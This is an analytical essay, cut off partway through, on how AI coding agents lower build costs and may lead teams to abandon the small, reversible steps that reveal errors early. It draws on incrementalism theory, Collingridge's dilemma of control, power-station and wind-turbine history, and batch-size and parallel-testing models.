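# Cheap building and the loss of iterative feedback as a safety mechanism

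## Small steps, feedback and the falling cost of building

Iterative development is the practice of building something in small steps, putting each version to use, and correcting it before starting the next. Software engineers work this way, AI laboratories have described their model releases in the same terms, and political scientists have recommended something similar for public policy since the 1950s. The reasoning in each field is much the same. Nobody can foresee every error, so it is better to find errors one at a time, while they are small. For most of the history of software, cost also favoured small steps, because building took so much labour that few teams could afford to finish something large before learning whether a small part of it worked. AI systems have now taken over much of that labour. If building becomes cheap, people may stop working in the small steps that reveal errors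 early.

### The feedback loop and its four conditions

A feedback loop is the cycle of making a change, seeing what it does, and correcting it. In software, developers record their work as commits, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) defines as reversible changes to a body of code. After finishing a piece of work, a developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it joins the main program. The team then packages the merged changes into a release. The batch is the amount of change in one release. If a release goes wrong, the team may attempt a rollback, a return to the previous version.

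This loop protects people only if the step is small enough that they can bear its failure, the error becomes visible in time, someone can trace the error to its cause, and the step is reversible. If any of these conditions is missing, people may still learn from the error, but they tend to learn after the harm is done.

Whether a failure is bearable depends on what the step affects, and the number of changed lines is only a rough guide to that. One wrong line in an infusion pump's software can kill a patient, while a large faulty change to a colour scheme will only annoy people for a while.

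An error is visible in time if someone notices it before it has spread or before others have built on top of it. A crash is hard to overlook, but a program that returns a plausible wrong number can run for years. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared AI agents with chatbots on statistical programming. The agents removed almost all the loud failures, in which the script did not run or did not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script ran and returned a wrong value. A researcher who switches to an agent therefore gets fewer errors, but most of the remaining ones are silent.

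Software engineers have most often argued for small batches on the grounds that they make bugs easier to trace. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, *Q: What do DevOps people mean when they talk about small batches?*, describes a team whose big releases had held hundreds or thousands of changes, any of which might have caused a bug. After the team moved to small batches, the source of a bug was usually obvious, and the developer who had to fix it still remembered the code. That second advantage weakens when no person wrote the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the AI lab Anthropic now has its model Claude write roughly 90% of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. Few large programs ever had one person who understood all of them, but somebody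 could usually explain what each change was for.

DORA, a research programme on software delivery, observes that teams recover more easily from a failed change when the change is small. But a rollback restores little besides code. It does not bring back deleted customer records or reverse a payment, and a lab that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Here, a reversible step means one that people can withdraw without unacceptable harm or expense after they have seen its effects.

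### Ten changes or a hundred

A larger batch of changes is more likely to contain a fault. If each change independently has a 1% chance of containing one, a batch of n changes contains at least one fault with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 changes and 63% for 100. Changes that are harmless alone can also be harmful together, and the number of pairs that might interact, n(n − 1)/2, grows roughly with the square of the batch size.

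| | Batch of 10 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one fault | 9.6% | 63% |
| Chance that a faulty batch holds more than one fault | 4% | 42% |
| Pairs of changes that could interact | 45 | 4,950 |
| Sound changes lost in a rollback, if one change is faulty | 9 | 99 |

Shipping changes in large batches does not create more independent faults than shipping them in small ones. A team that ships the same hundred changes as ten batches of ten still expects one fault overall, and still has a 63% chance of at least one. The number of pairs of changes that could interact also ends up the same. Once all hundred changes are live, there are 4,950 pairs, however the changes arrived. The last batch of ten adds 945 of them, 45 within the batch and 900 with changes that users already have.

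The difference appears after something breaks, when an engineer has to search ten changes in the small batch or a hundred in the large one. If she has a test that reproduces the fault, the large batch is a modest handicap, because she can search by halves and needs at most seven trials instead of four. Without such a test she has to read and reason, and in the large batch there is a 42% chance that another fault remains after she finds the first. Rolling back the large batch also withdraws 99 sound changes along with the bad one, which gives the team a reason to hesitate.

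The large batch also exposes more people to untried changes at once, with no warning from an earlier failure, because it alters more parts of the product on the same day. The first change isn't released until the hundredth is ready. DORA's *Working in small batches* warns about a version of this mistake, in which teams divide their work properly but regroup the pieces before testing or release. This delays finding out whether the changes have defects and whether anyone wanted them.

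Both small and large batches occur in practice. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports averages of 7 to 14 commits per release for several open-source AI coding tools, about 52 for GitHub's command-line program and 421 for the code editor VS Code. Commits vary in size, so the comparison is rough. At the fault rate in the example, almost 99% of releases with 421 changes would contain at least one fault. A project that releases in such large batches has to catch most of its faults before release, because it cannot rely on small steps to reveal them afterwards.

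### How far build cost has fallen

Build cost is the money, labour and time needed to produce a working version of something, before anyone checks or uses it. It has fallen mainly because of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. The fall is recent. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which agentic tools still made experienced developers 19% less productive.

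Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a leading lab. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged. By May 2026 the share was above 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) puts the share above 90% in September and reports a 45-fold rise in output.

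Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One of its examples shows the change more clearly. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a single class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, which is more time than anyone would have spent on it.

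Anthropic sells the tool it is describing, so figures from elsewhere are useful, and they are lower. DX, a company that measures software teams, reports in *AI in engineering* that AI wrote a little over half of its customers' merged code in the second quarter of 2026. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, studied seven of METR's own technical staff. It estimated that they saved time by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 on tasks done with an agent in January 2026, and treated that as a soft upper bound on the true benefit. The figures differ on how far the cost of building has fallen, but none suggests that it is the same as in 2024.

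Building software now takes less labour, but spending on tools has risen. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its spending on tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. That is still little compared with an engineer's salary, but "cheap" here refers to human time.

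### What has not become cheap

Besides building a working version, someone has to check it, operate it once people use it, and undo it if it fails. The cost of this other work doesn't necessarily fall when building becomes cheaper.

Demirer and colleagues matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, with records of when each began using AI tools, and estimated the tools' effect at successive stages of production. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The effect fell to 2.8 times for commits, 2.5 times for pull requests and 1.3 times for releases.

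Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, much of it human, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value above 1 would mean that plentiful code could make up for scarce review. The paper's estimate is 0.25. In its model, if the supply of code grows without limit while the effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at that stage can grow by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the weight of the incoming code in that stage's output. If θ were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 26%. The estimates come from observing developers who chose their own tools, and a count of releases does not measure their quality, but the effect falls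 from 17 to 1.3, so the estimates could be well off and the drop would still be large.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to most of the rest, so the company handled the extra volume partly by automating review. Automated checks also require computing and engineering work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's automated test jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched the service that selects the tests three times before they found a lasting solution.

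Part of the work of checking code is understanding it, and that part may have become harder. Programmers who write code by hand more or less understand it by the time they finish. Gross points out in *Code is Cheap(er)* that they can only understand generated code by reading it afterwards, which programmers generally find harder than writing. He concludes that people should use AI in increments and avoid massive changes that nobody can follow, unless the changes are mechanical and add no new behaviour.

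Operating costs can jump where a system was built for human speed. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, summarises an account by Anthropic's engineers. The company merged roughly 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day by September. That was too much for Git, the standard program for recording and reversing changes, so Anthropic replaced it with its own system.

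How hard an error is to undo depends least on how much work the software takes to build. An agent can write a replacement in an hour, but by then customers may have entered data in the new format, and other teams may have built on the faulty version. How much of this has happened depends mostly on how long the error went unnoticed.

### Three views

People who accept all these figures still disagree about how cheap building affects the habit of taking small steps. Some expect steps to get larger, because each release needs about the same review, testing and approval whatever its size, so a team that can build five features in an afternoon will be tempted to release them together. Others expect mistakes to become easier to undo, because the agents that build quickly can also write tests and repair or rebuild whatever turns out to be wrong. A third group thinks iteration could never correct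 the worst errors, because people can't learn from and fix a failure that they don't survive, don't notice or can't reverse, however cheap the next version is.

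## Why students of policy and technology have favoured small steps

All three views rest on the assumption that small steps have protected people from their own mistakes. The arguments for this assumption predate the software industry and concern laws, public budgets and power stations. Political scientists use the term "incrementalism" for the doctrine that people deciding under uncertainty should make small changes and correct each one based on its results.

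### Learning from small mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its modern form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He contrasted utopian engineers, who draw up a plan for a whole society and then try to build it, with piecemeal engineers, who pick an urgent evil such as unemployment, change one institution, and compare the results with what they expected. His main objection to the utopians was that they could learn little from failure, because reformers who change everything at once cannot tell which measure caused which result. He also expected a government fully committed to one plan to silence complaints, which are one of the main ways it could find out that the plan was going wrong.

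He thought piecemeal reform could be bold, as long as it was not so complex that reformers could no longer tell which change had caused which effect. An engineer looking for one faulty change among a hundred has the same difficulty.

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, based his case for small steps on the way officials work. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) he imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The textbook method would require her to list every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, rank them, list every possible policy, predict the effects of each and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this. The official lacks the time and the information, and she doesn't know how much unemployment she would accept for steadier prices until she has to choose between two policies. She can instead compare a few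 policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, see what happens and choose again. Lindblom called this the method of successive limited comparisons.

Small steps make up for some of what an official doesn't know. She can roughly predict the effects of the next step from earlier steps of the same kind, so she needs no theory about things nobody has tried. Each step also tests her prediction about the previous one, and if she was wrong, she can correct the mistake sooner than she could after a big reform.

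A policymaker who takes small steps will still overlook things, and Lindblom relied on other people to notice them. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts his view that every important interest has a watchdog, and that policy emerges as the various groups protest, bargain and adjust to one another. People's objections are thus a second safeguard in his method, alongside the small steps. This safeguard fails if the people harmed don't know they are being harmed, or if nobody has to listen to them.

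In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke set out where the method applies by sorting decisions according to the size of the change and how well people understand its effects. Formal analysis works for small changes that people understand well. Most ordinary politics, in their view, involves small changes that people understand poorly, and for these they recommended a version of Lindblom's method that they called disjointed incrementalism. They had no established method for large changes that people understand poorly, such as wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities, so incrementalism began as advice for people who could still choose how large a change to make.

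### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, extended the argument to machines in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He saw that people can change a technology most easily when they know least about it. Early on, they know too little about the harm to justify interfering. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the full passage describing this dilemma. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission on motoring thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time anyone understood the larger problems, towns and jobs depended on cars.

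Better forecasting would not help much, because many of an early technology's effects do not exist yet. The technology is still changing, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that its effects become evident only when people deploy it, scale it up and build institutions around it. Collingridge concluded that people should choose technologies they can still change after they have learned more. He measured this by control cost, the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. If the control cost is unknown, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since abandoning it would lose less money. Genus and Stirling also describe a related quality, insensitivity to error, which a technology has if people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the outcome.

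A technology becomes entrenched over time as other technologies and institutions adapt to it, so that changing it would mean changing them as well. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, because rivals work to perfect one design and stop exploring others. He also described a trap in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage build extra power stations, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth in demand then seems to show that the planners were right.

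In *The Management of Scale* (1992) Collingridge listed the marks of an inflexible technology and traced them through nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. There are four, and each interferes with learning in its own way:

| Mark | How it interferes with learning |
|---|---|
| Large units | There are few of them to learn from, and each failure is expensive |
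| Long lead time | People commit to later units before the first has produced results |
| Heavy capital | Abandoning a mistake means writing off a great deal of money |
| Dependence on special infrastructure | The supporting works have little other use, so there is pressure to keep going |

Collingridge wanted societies to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps. Genus and Stirling think he was vague about how to do this. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they would prevail against large organisations. They add that his advice is ill-suited to a problem such as climate change, which calls for fast change on a large scale. In the case he knew best, nuclear power, a government may have chosen the technology partly for the features he counted against it, because large units and heavy capital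 suit central control by the state.

### Trial and error with dangerous things

Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988), even where an error can kill people. He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which regulators allow something new only after its makers have shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky objected that nobody can show this without trials. He also thought that regulators who followed the rule would overlook the deaths that something new could prevent. If they hold back a medicine until its safety is certain, they prevent the deaths it would have caused but allow the ones it would have prevented.

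Wildavsky preferred what he called resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear, and he thought societies gained it by making mistakes and recovering from them. He accepted that prevention was better where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. The main difficulty is a danger that nobody can predict and that would be too large to recover from. Wildavsky thought a society that had grown richer and more knowledgeable through many trials would be best placed to meet it. This is plausible for a new disease, but much less plausible if one of the trials causes the danger.

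In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse examined how regulators, mostly in the United States, dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They found that regulators at their best put strong precautions in place at the start, ran experiments to find out how large the danger was, and then relaxed or tightened the precautions. These regulators neither waited for a disaster nor demanded proof of safety.

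Genetic engineering is their clearest example. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risk that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories. The following year the US National Institutes of Health required stricter containment for experiments thought to be more dangerous, and ruled out some experiments altogether. Researchers then deliberately tested some of the feared accidents. The results were reassuring, and the institutes began to relax the rules in 1978. The precautions had limited the harm an error could do while people learned how strict the rules needed to be.

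American nuclear regulators had relied on a containment building to hold whatever escaped from a damaged core. That was reasonable for small reactors, but in the mid-1960s, when utilities were ordering much larger ones, advisers realised that one of these larger cores could melt through the containment if it lost its cooling. The regulators then had to rely on preventing such an accident. Building larger reactors had removed a precaution that made errors survivable, without anyone deciding to remove it.

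Morone and Woodhouse chose to study dangers that had mostly not yet led to catastrophe. Their cases show that cautious trial and error can work with dangerous technologies, but not how often it fails.

### Power stations that grew too fast

Electricity generation offers a fairly direct test, because engineers enlarged the machines faster than they gained experience of running them. They had good reason to want bigger machines. In Soviet figures printed in *Scale in Production Systems* (Buzacott, Cantley and colleagues, 1982), a 2,400 MW power station needed 40% less investment per megawatt than a 200 MW station, and 76% fewer operating staff. Until about the 1950s, manufacturers had usually run one size for some years before designing the next. In 1989 the historian Richard Hirsh, writing about American utilities, called this older practice "design by experience" and the newer practice of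 enlarging machines ahead of experience "design by extrapolation".

In Britain, individual generating units grew from 30–60 MW after the war to 500 MW in the 1960s. The first 500 MW unit, at Ferrybridge in Yorkshire, began generating in 1966. By then the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, had already ordered many more. According to Hansard (1969), the record of debates in Parliament, the board ordered 24,000 MW of new plant between 1961 and 1964 for about £1,240 million, much of it in units of the new size. A minister admitted that this was too much, because the board had overestimated future demand. The board ordered only 6,000 MW over the next four years.

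Britain had power cuts even with too much generating plant on order. In December 1969, one member of Parliament asked why the authorities had cut supplies within days of the first cold spell, and another asked why several generating sets had failed (Hansard, 1969). The minister replied that the board's plant could produce about 45,500 MW and that demand that winter had reached about 36,000 MW, so on paper the board had a quarter more capacity than it needed. Hansard's *Central Electricity Generating Board* reports that the 500 MW units were available for an average of 64% of peak periods the following winter, which made each worth about 320 MW for planning purposes.

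A committee of inquiry under Alan Wilson had by then recommended that the industry run any prototype for two years before ordering more of the same kind. When a member of Parliament asked about this in January 1970, the minister replied that the machines were so large and expensive that the first one ordered was inevitably a prototype, and that later ones had much the same trouble in commissioning (Hansard, 1970). He may have been right that a separate prototype was impractical, but he was in effect admitting that the board was experimenting on the whole country.

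The 500 MW units eventually worked. Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, reports that engineers solved most of the early problems and used the experience to design the 660 MW units that followed. The board learned from its mistakes, but only after it had bought dozens of units that repeated them. Any new design might have incurred some of the cost, and the figures don't show how much a slower programme would have saved.

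Nuclear power scaled up in the same way in several countries at once. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 51 reactors of the most common type were running at the end of 1970, and the first generation of them had reached about 250 MW. Another 125 were under construction, averaging 600 MW each. Most of the experience had come from reactors far smaller than the ones being built.

Size alone did not cause the trouble. Airliners also grew for decades, up to the Boeing 747, while the rate of fatal accidents fell. A study in Buzacott and colleagues' book credits long, steady development and a tradition of applying scientific methods to every part of the business. By contrast, the same book reports that by the late 1970s manufacturers were already building generating units larger than the most economical size.

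### Wind turbines that grew slowly

After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and German governments tried to develop wind power by going almost directly to very large machines, but neither programme led to a turbine that sold. NASA ran the American programme, which went from a 100 kW turbine in 1975 to a 2 MW one in 1979 and a 3.2 MW one in 1987. The largest German turbine before the crisis had produced 100 kW. In 1983 German engineers finished Growian, a 3 MW turbine with a rotor 100 metres across. Its hub cracked, and it ran for only about 420 hours before its owners took it down.

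Small Danish workshops that had made farm machinery started by selling turbines of only 22 to 30 kW in the late 1970s, then moved up to 55 kW around 1980, about 100 kW in the mid-1980s and 500 kW in the early 1990s. Until the mid-1980s each size was roughly double the last, and each was in daily use on farms while the makers designed the next. By then Danish companies were supplying around half of the new turbines in California. The historian Matthias Heymann, in *Signs of Hubris* (1998), calculated that between 1975 and 1988 the American government spent about twenty times as much on wind research as the Danish government, and the German government about five times as much.

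American companies also sold small turbines in California in the early 1980s, and many of those broke down, so small size alone does not explain why the Danish turbines did better. Tax credits rewarded American investors for putting turbines up, whether or not they ran well. Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe, who compared the two industries in *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (2003), attribute much of the Danish success to the way people shared what went wrong. Owners published the output and breakdowns of their machines in a monthly magazine, so a maker could not hide a bad design. A national test station at Risø had to approve a turbine before the buyer could claim a subsidy, and its engineers turned each kind of failure into a requirement for the next model. After a runaway rotor, for instance, they required a second, independent brake.

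Building in small steps kept the Danish failures cheap, and people learned from them through the magazine and the test station. American makers' failures were also cheap, but the makers had little comparable help in learning from them. The turbines still became large despite growing slowly. Commercial makers passed Growian's 3 MW in the early 2000s, and the largest offshore turbines now produce about five times as much.

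### Where small steps fail

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist and early critic of Lindblom, argued in 1964 that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes much. Otherwise people can learn little from past steps about the next one, and small adjustments preserve policies that ought to be replaced. Dror also feared that officials who disliked change would use Lindblom's theory as an excuse. His point about means applies to coding agents, because a manager's sense of how much a team can build in a month, and how much of it reviewers can read, comes from a time when people wrote the code.

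The sociologist Amitai Etzioni raised a different objection, that small steps need a direction. In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), he pointed out that many small decisions merely carry out an earlier large one, such as a declaration of war. He proposed that decision-makers work like a weather satellite with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that examines whatever looks odd in the first picture. They would survey the main options broadly from time to time and proceed by small steps in between. This is a sensible correction, although it leaves open how often to repeat the broad survey.

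Some goals do not divide into small steps. In *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), Paul Schulman gave the example of the American programme to land people on the Moon. A smaller budget would not have bought part of a landing. Such a programme needs a large commitment before it produces anything, and Schulman thought it would tend to collapse if its backers tried to cut it to a modest size. Engineers can still test the parts of a rocket in small steps, as NASA did, so his argument applies more to the decision to start such a programme than to the work that follows.

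Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner made the objection that matters most for safety in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), where they argued that the results of small steps can mislead. Some effects appear only past a threshold. A town that puts slightly more sewage into a lake each year may see clear water every summer until the fish die, and each clear summer will have seemed to confirm that the next increase was safe. Other effects are delayed, so people take many more steps before the harm from the first one appears. To know whether they face a threshold or a delay, people need a theory of how the lake works, the sort of knowledge that small steps were supposed to make unnecessary.

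Lindblom replied to his critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He denied that small steps had to mean slow change, since a quick succession of them can transform a policy sooner than a big once-in-a-generation reform. He blamed the slowness of American politics on the many people who could veto a change, and said they would block large changes even more readily. He conceded that analysts should sometimes think speculatively about distant possibilities. He also no longer trusted the watchdogs as much as he had in 1959, because business had far more influence than other groups and some large questions were never debated.

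His point about speed answers Dror well, but faster changes make the problem of delayed effects worse. If a team makes a change every *t* days and the harm from a change takes *L* days to show, the team will have made about *L/t* further changes before it learns about the harm from the first. If a fault takes a month to appear, a team that releases monthly will have made about one further change by then, while a team that releases daily will have made about thirty. Each of the thirty is small, but for learning about that fault they amount to one large step. The generating board was in this position in the early 1960s, when it placed several years of orders before its first large unit had run.

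Later research supports Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning more than his description of politics. Purdy (2024), in *Incrementalism*, summarises studies of government budgets that found occasional large jumps among the small adjustments, including one that covered the US federal budget from 1791 to 2010. These findings count against the claim that governments always move by small steps, but do not settle whether they should. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that disjointed incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy for policy. Its main parts, including searching close to what already works and adapting over repeated attempts, were flourishing, and computer science was among the fields that used them most.

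### What remains of Collingridge's argument when building is cheap

A program that an agent can write in an afternoon lacks two of Collingridge's four marks, heavy capital and long lead time. (The AI models behind the agents depend on data centres that have all four.) On one reading of Collingridge, this is very good news, because he recommended low fixed costs to anyone who could not foresee the consequences of a mistake. A team that has spent almost nothing on a program has little reason to defend it. The team can also build several rival versions to keep its options open, as he advised.

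His dilemma supports the opposite reading. People still need time to find out what a technology does, and cheap building does not by itself shorten that time. But it lets the technology spread sooner, so users may come to depend on it while they still know little about it. Long lead times also gave outsiders a chance to object before the technology existed.

Suppose that in 1961 a 500 MW generating unit had cost almost nothing and taken a week to install. The board could have run one for two years, as the Wilson committee later advised, and lost very little by waiting. It could also have installed 48 before the next winter, enough to supply the whole 24,000 MW, and discovered the same faults in all of them during the first cold spell. Replacing the units would have been cheap, but the power cuts would already have done their harm.

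Collingridge's cases cannot settle which reading is right, because his reactors, tower blocks, irrigation schemes and space shuttles were expensive and slow to build as well as large and hard to remove. He never had to separate the trouble caused by the cost of building them from the trouble caused by the number of people who had come to depend on them.

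## The view that cheap building makes steps larger

If generating units had been almost free in 1961, the board could have installed one or forty-eight. People who expect cheap building to make steps larger think that many organisations, even careful ones, would choose forty-eight. They argue that teams took small steps partly because building was expensive, so a team that watches its own costs will take larger ones when building is cheap. The argument depends on something else staying slow or expensive, such as getting a release approved or waiting for a trial's result.

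### How many changes to put in a release

In 1913 the engineer Ford Harris published a formula for how many parts a factory should make at once. Setting up a machine costs the same whether it makes ten parts or a thousand, which favours long runs, but finished parts cost money to store, which favours short ones. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) compares the choice to buying eggs, where a year's supply saves trips to the shop but most of the eggs will spoil.

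Software teams face the same choice when they decide how much to release at once. Reviewing, testing and approving a release is like setting up the machine, and finished changes waiting for release are like parts in storage. Users have to do without those changes until they are released.

Let D be the number of changes a team finishes each month, S the fixed cost of a release, and H the cost of holding one finished change for a month. A team that releases Q changes at a time makes D/Q releases a month and has Q/2 finished changes waiting on average. Its monthly cost is therefore

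DS/Q + HQ/2.

Release costs fall as the batch grows, while holding costs rise. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

Q = √(2DS/H).

Suppose a team finishes 100 changes a month, spends 20 hours on each release and loses 0.4 hours for each month that a finished change waits. Releasing in batches of 100 minimizes the total hours, so the team releases once a month. Coding agents then raise its output tenfold.

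| | Before agents | Tenfold output | Tenfold output and a tenth of the release cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes finished per month | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed cost per release | 20 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Best batch | 100 | 316 | 100 |
| Releases per month | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Monthly cost of releasing and holding | 40 hours | 126 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance that a release contains a fault, at 1% per change | 63% | 96% | 63% |

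If only output rises, releases become both larger and more frequent. Users get finished changes sooner, after an average wait of about five days instead of fifteen. But when something breaks, an engineer has to search 316 changes instead of 100, and should expect three faults among them instead of one. If the holding cost stays the same, the cost of a release must fall tenfold to bring the batch back to 100.

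Demirer and colleagues estimate 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, which also suggests that batches grew. With fixed costs unchanged, the formula predicts about 1.7 times as many releases, so batches seem to have grown somewhat more than it implies.

The holding cost may also fall. When changes were expensive, teams made the ones that users wanted most. Agents also make changes that nobody would have paid for before, and delaying one of those by a month does little harm. If the average holding cost in the example halved, the best batch size would rise from 316 to 447.

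The formula can just as easily favour small steps, because it depends on the fixed cost of a release as much as on output. According to Harvard Business Review, some software companies went from testing large batches every 90 days to testing small ones several times a day, after advances in information technology made this practical. A maker of computer peripherals cut its software testing time from 48 months to 2.5 and had a third fewer defects, although the article calls these results exceptional. Coding agents could have a similar effect where most of the fixed cost comes from testing that a machine can do, but they are less likely to help where it comes from a regulator's approval or a customer's own acceptance trial.

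The formula also assumes that a large release takes no longer to approve than a small one. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* disputes this, based on experience reviewing a program of more than a million lines, where one recent pull request changed over 10,000 of them. It argues that review gets exponentially harder as a change gets larger, because the reviewer has to understand how the new code interacts with everything else. "Exponentially" is probably loose, but the formula would fail even if the difficulty grew much more slowly.

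Suppose, again as an illustration, that reviewers need about 14 seconds (0.004 hours) to check each pair of untried changes in a release against each other. A hundred changes then take about 20 hours of extra work. If k is the time per pair, the monthly cost gains a term of roughly kDQ/2, and the best batch becomes

Q = √(2DS/(H + kD)).

For the example team, this gives a best batch of 71 changes before agents and 95 after. However much the agents produce, the best batch never exceeds √(2S/k), which is 100. Because large releases take so long to read, careful review limits their size.

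The limit disappears if reviewers stop reading the code. *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* describes a hypothetical team so overwhelmed by pull requests that it skims the code during boring meetings and approves it anyway. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by any human had fallen to 68%. A team that stops checking how changes interact saves the 14 seconds per pair, and its most efficient batch size goes back up to 316.

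Large batches can also form without anyone choosing them. According to Harvard Business Review, when people are already busy almost all the time, 5% more work can double the time it takes to finish. If reviewers are already that busy when agents arrive, finished changes pile up, and if the team eventually releases them all at once, the batch is very large.

### Several designs at once

Another way to take a larger step is to try several designs at once instead of one after another. *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development* (Reinertsen, 2011) illustrates the disadvantage with a lottery. A ticket costs $2 and pays $200 if both digits of a two-digit number are right. A player can buy both digits at once, or pay $1 for the first, find out whether it is right, and then decide whether to pay $1 for the second. Nine times out of ten the first digit is wrong and the player keeps the second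 dollar, which saves 90 cents on average.

The saving depends on the price of the ticket. If the ticket cost two cents, waiting for the first result would save less than one cent, and few players would wait a day for that.

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) analyses the same trade-off for engineers. Each trial of a design costs c, and the delay from each round of trials costs d. Trying designs one at a time saves money because the engineers can stop when they find one that works, but it takes longer.

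Suppose that exactly one of four designs works and each is equally likely to be the one. Each design costs c to try, and each month-long round costs d. A team that tries the designs one at a time needs 1, 2, 3 or 4 trials with equal probability, or 2.5 on average, so its expected cost is 2.5(c + d). A team that tries all four at once pays 4c + d. The two costs are equal when c = d, and trying all four at once is cheaper when c is less than d.

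If a month's delay costs $30,000 and a trial costs $120,000, trying the four designs one at a time costs $375,000 on average, compared with $510,000 for trying them all together. If the cost of a trial falls to $3,000, trying them one at a time costs $82,500 on average, compared with $42,000 for all four together.

The team can also try the designs in groups, which is often cheaper than either extreme:

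| Cost of a trial | Cheapest plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3d | One at a time | 2.5c + 2.5d |
| Between d and 3d | Two together, then one at a time | 2.75c + 1.75d |
| Between d/3 and d | Three together, then the fourth if needed | 3.25c + 1.25d |
| Below d/3 | All four together | 4c + d |

Loch and colleagues proved more generally that as trials become cheaper, the best number to run at once goes up. They give the example of drug companies, which used to make and test perhaps five to ten chemical compounds in a round. After new methods cut the cost of each compound by orders of magnitude, the companies tested hundreds or thousands at a time.

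A team that tries every design at once can't use what the first trial would have taught it. In the model, a failed trial only rules out one design, but real failures often teach more. Suppose the first failure would show the team exactly which of the other three designs works. Trying one at a time would then take 1.75 trials on average instead of 2.5. Even so, trying all four together is cheaper once a trial costs less than a third of what a month's delay costs, so the team would be right, by its own accounts, to give up that lesson.

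Giving up the chance to learn from one design before using the others matters more for safety if the designs share a mistake. Four versions of a medical program might all display a dose in a way that nurses misread. If the team tried one version on a ward first, it could correct the other three before anyone used them.

But the price of building is only part of c. If people spend $12,000 worth of their time judging each design, a trial costs at least $12,000, even if an agent builds the design for nothing. With delay at $30,000 a month, trying all four designs together becomes cheapest only when the cost of a trial falls to $10,000, so the team would still hold one design back.

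Trials may become faster as well as cheaper. Loch and colleagues point out that computer simulation cut the time needed for some tests of car designs to almost nothing, which makes it practical to run many trials in quick succession and learn from each. If delay costs $30,000 a month, an hour's delay costs about $41. If an agent can build and fully test a design in an hour for $60, the team should start with two at once and then continue one at a time. Cheap building therefore favours simultaneous trials mainly where results are still slow to arrive, for instance because customers have to use a design for a month before its faults appear.

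Running several trials at once is not always a larger step for safety purposes. Four prototypes on a developer's own computer put nobody else at risk. But if the team gives each one to a different group of customers, all four groups are exposed before anyone has learned from the first trial.

### Expense as an accidental brake

High build costs used to give people a selfish reason to be careful. Suppose a company plans a large system with a 20% chance of a serious flaw that would force it to rebuild everything. Piloting the system on a small scale first would reveal the flaw but delay the launch, at a cost of $1 million.

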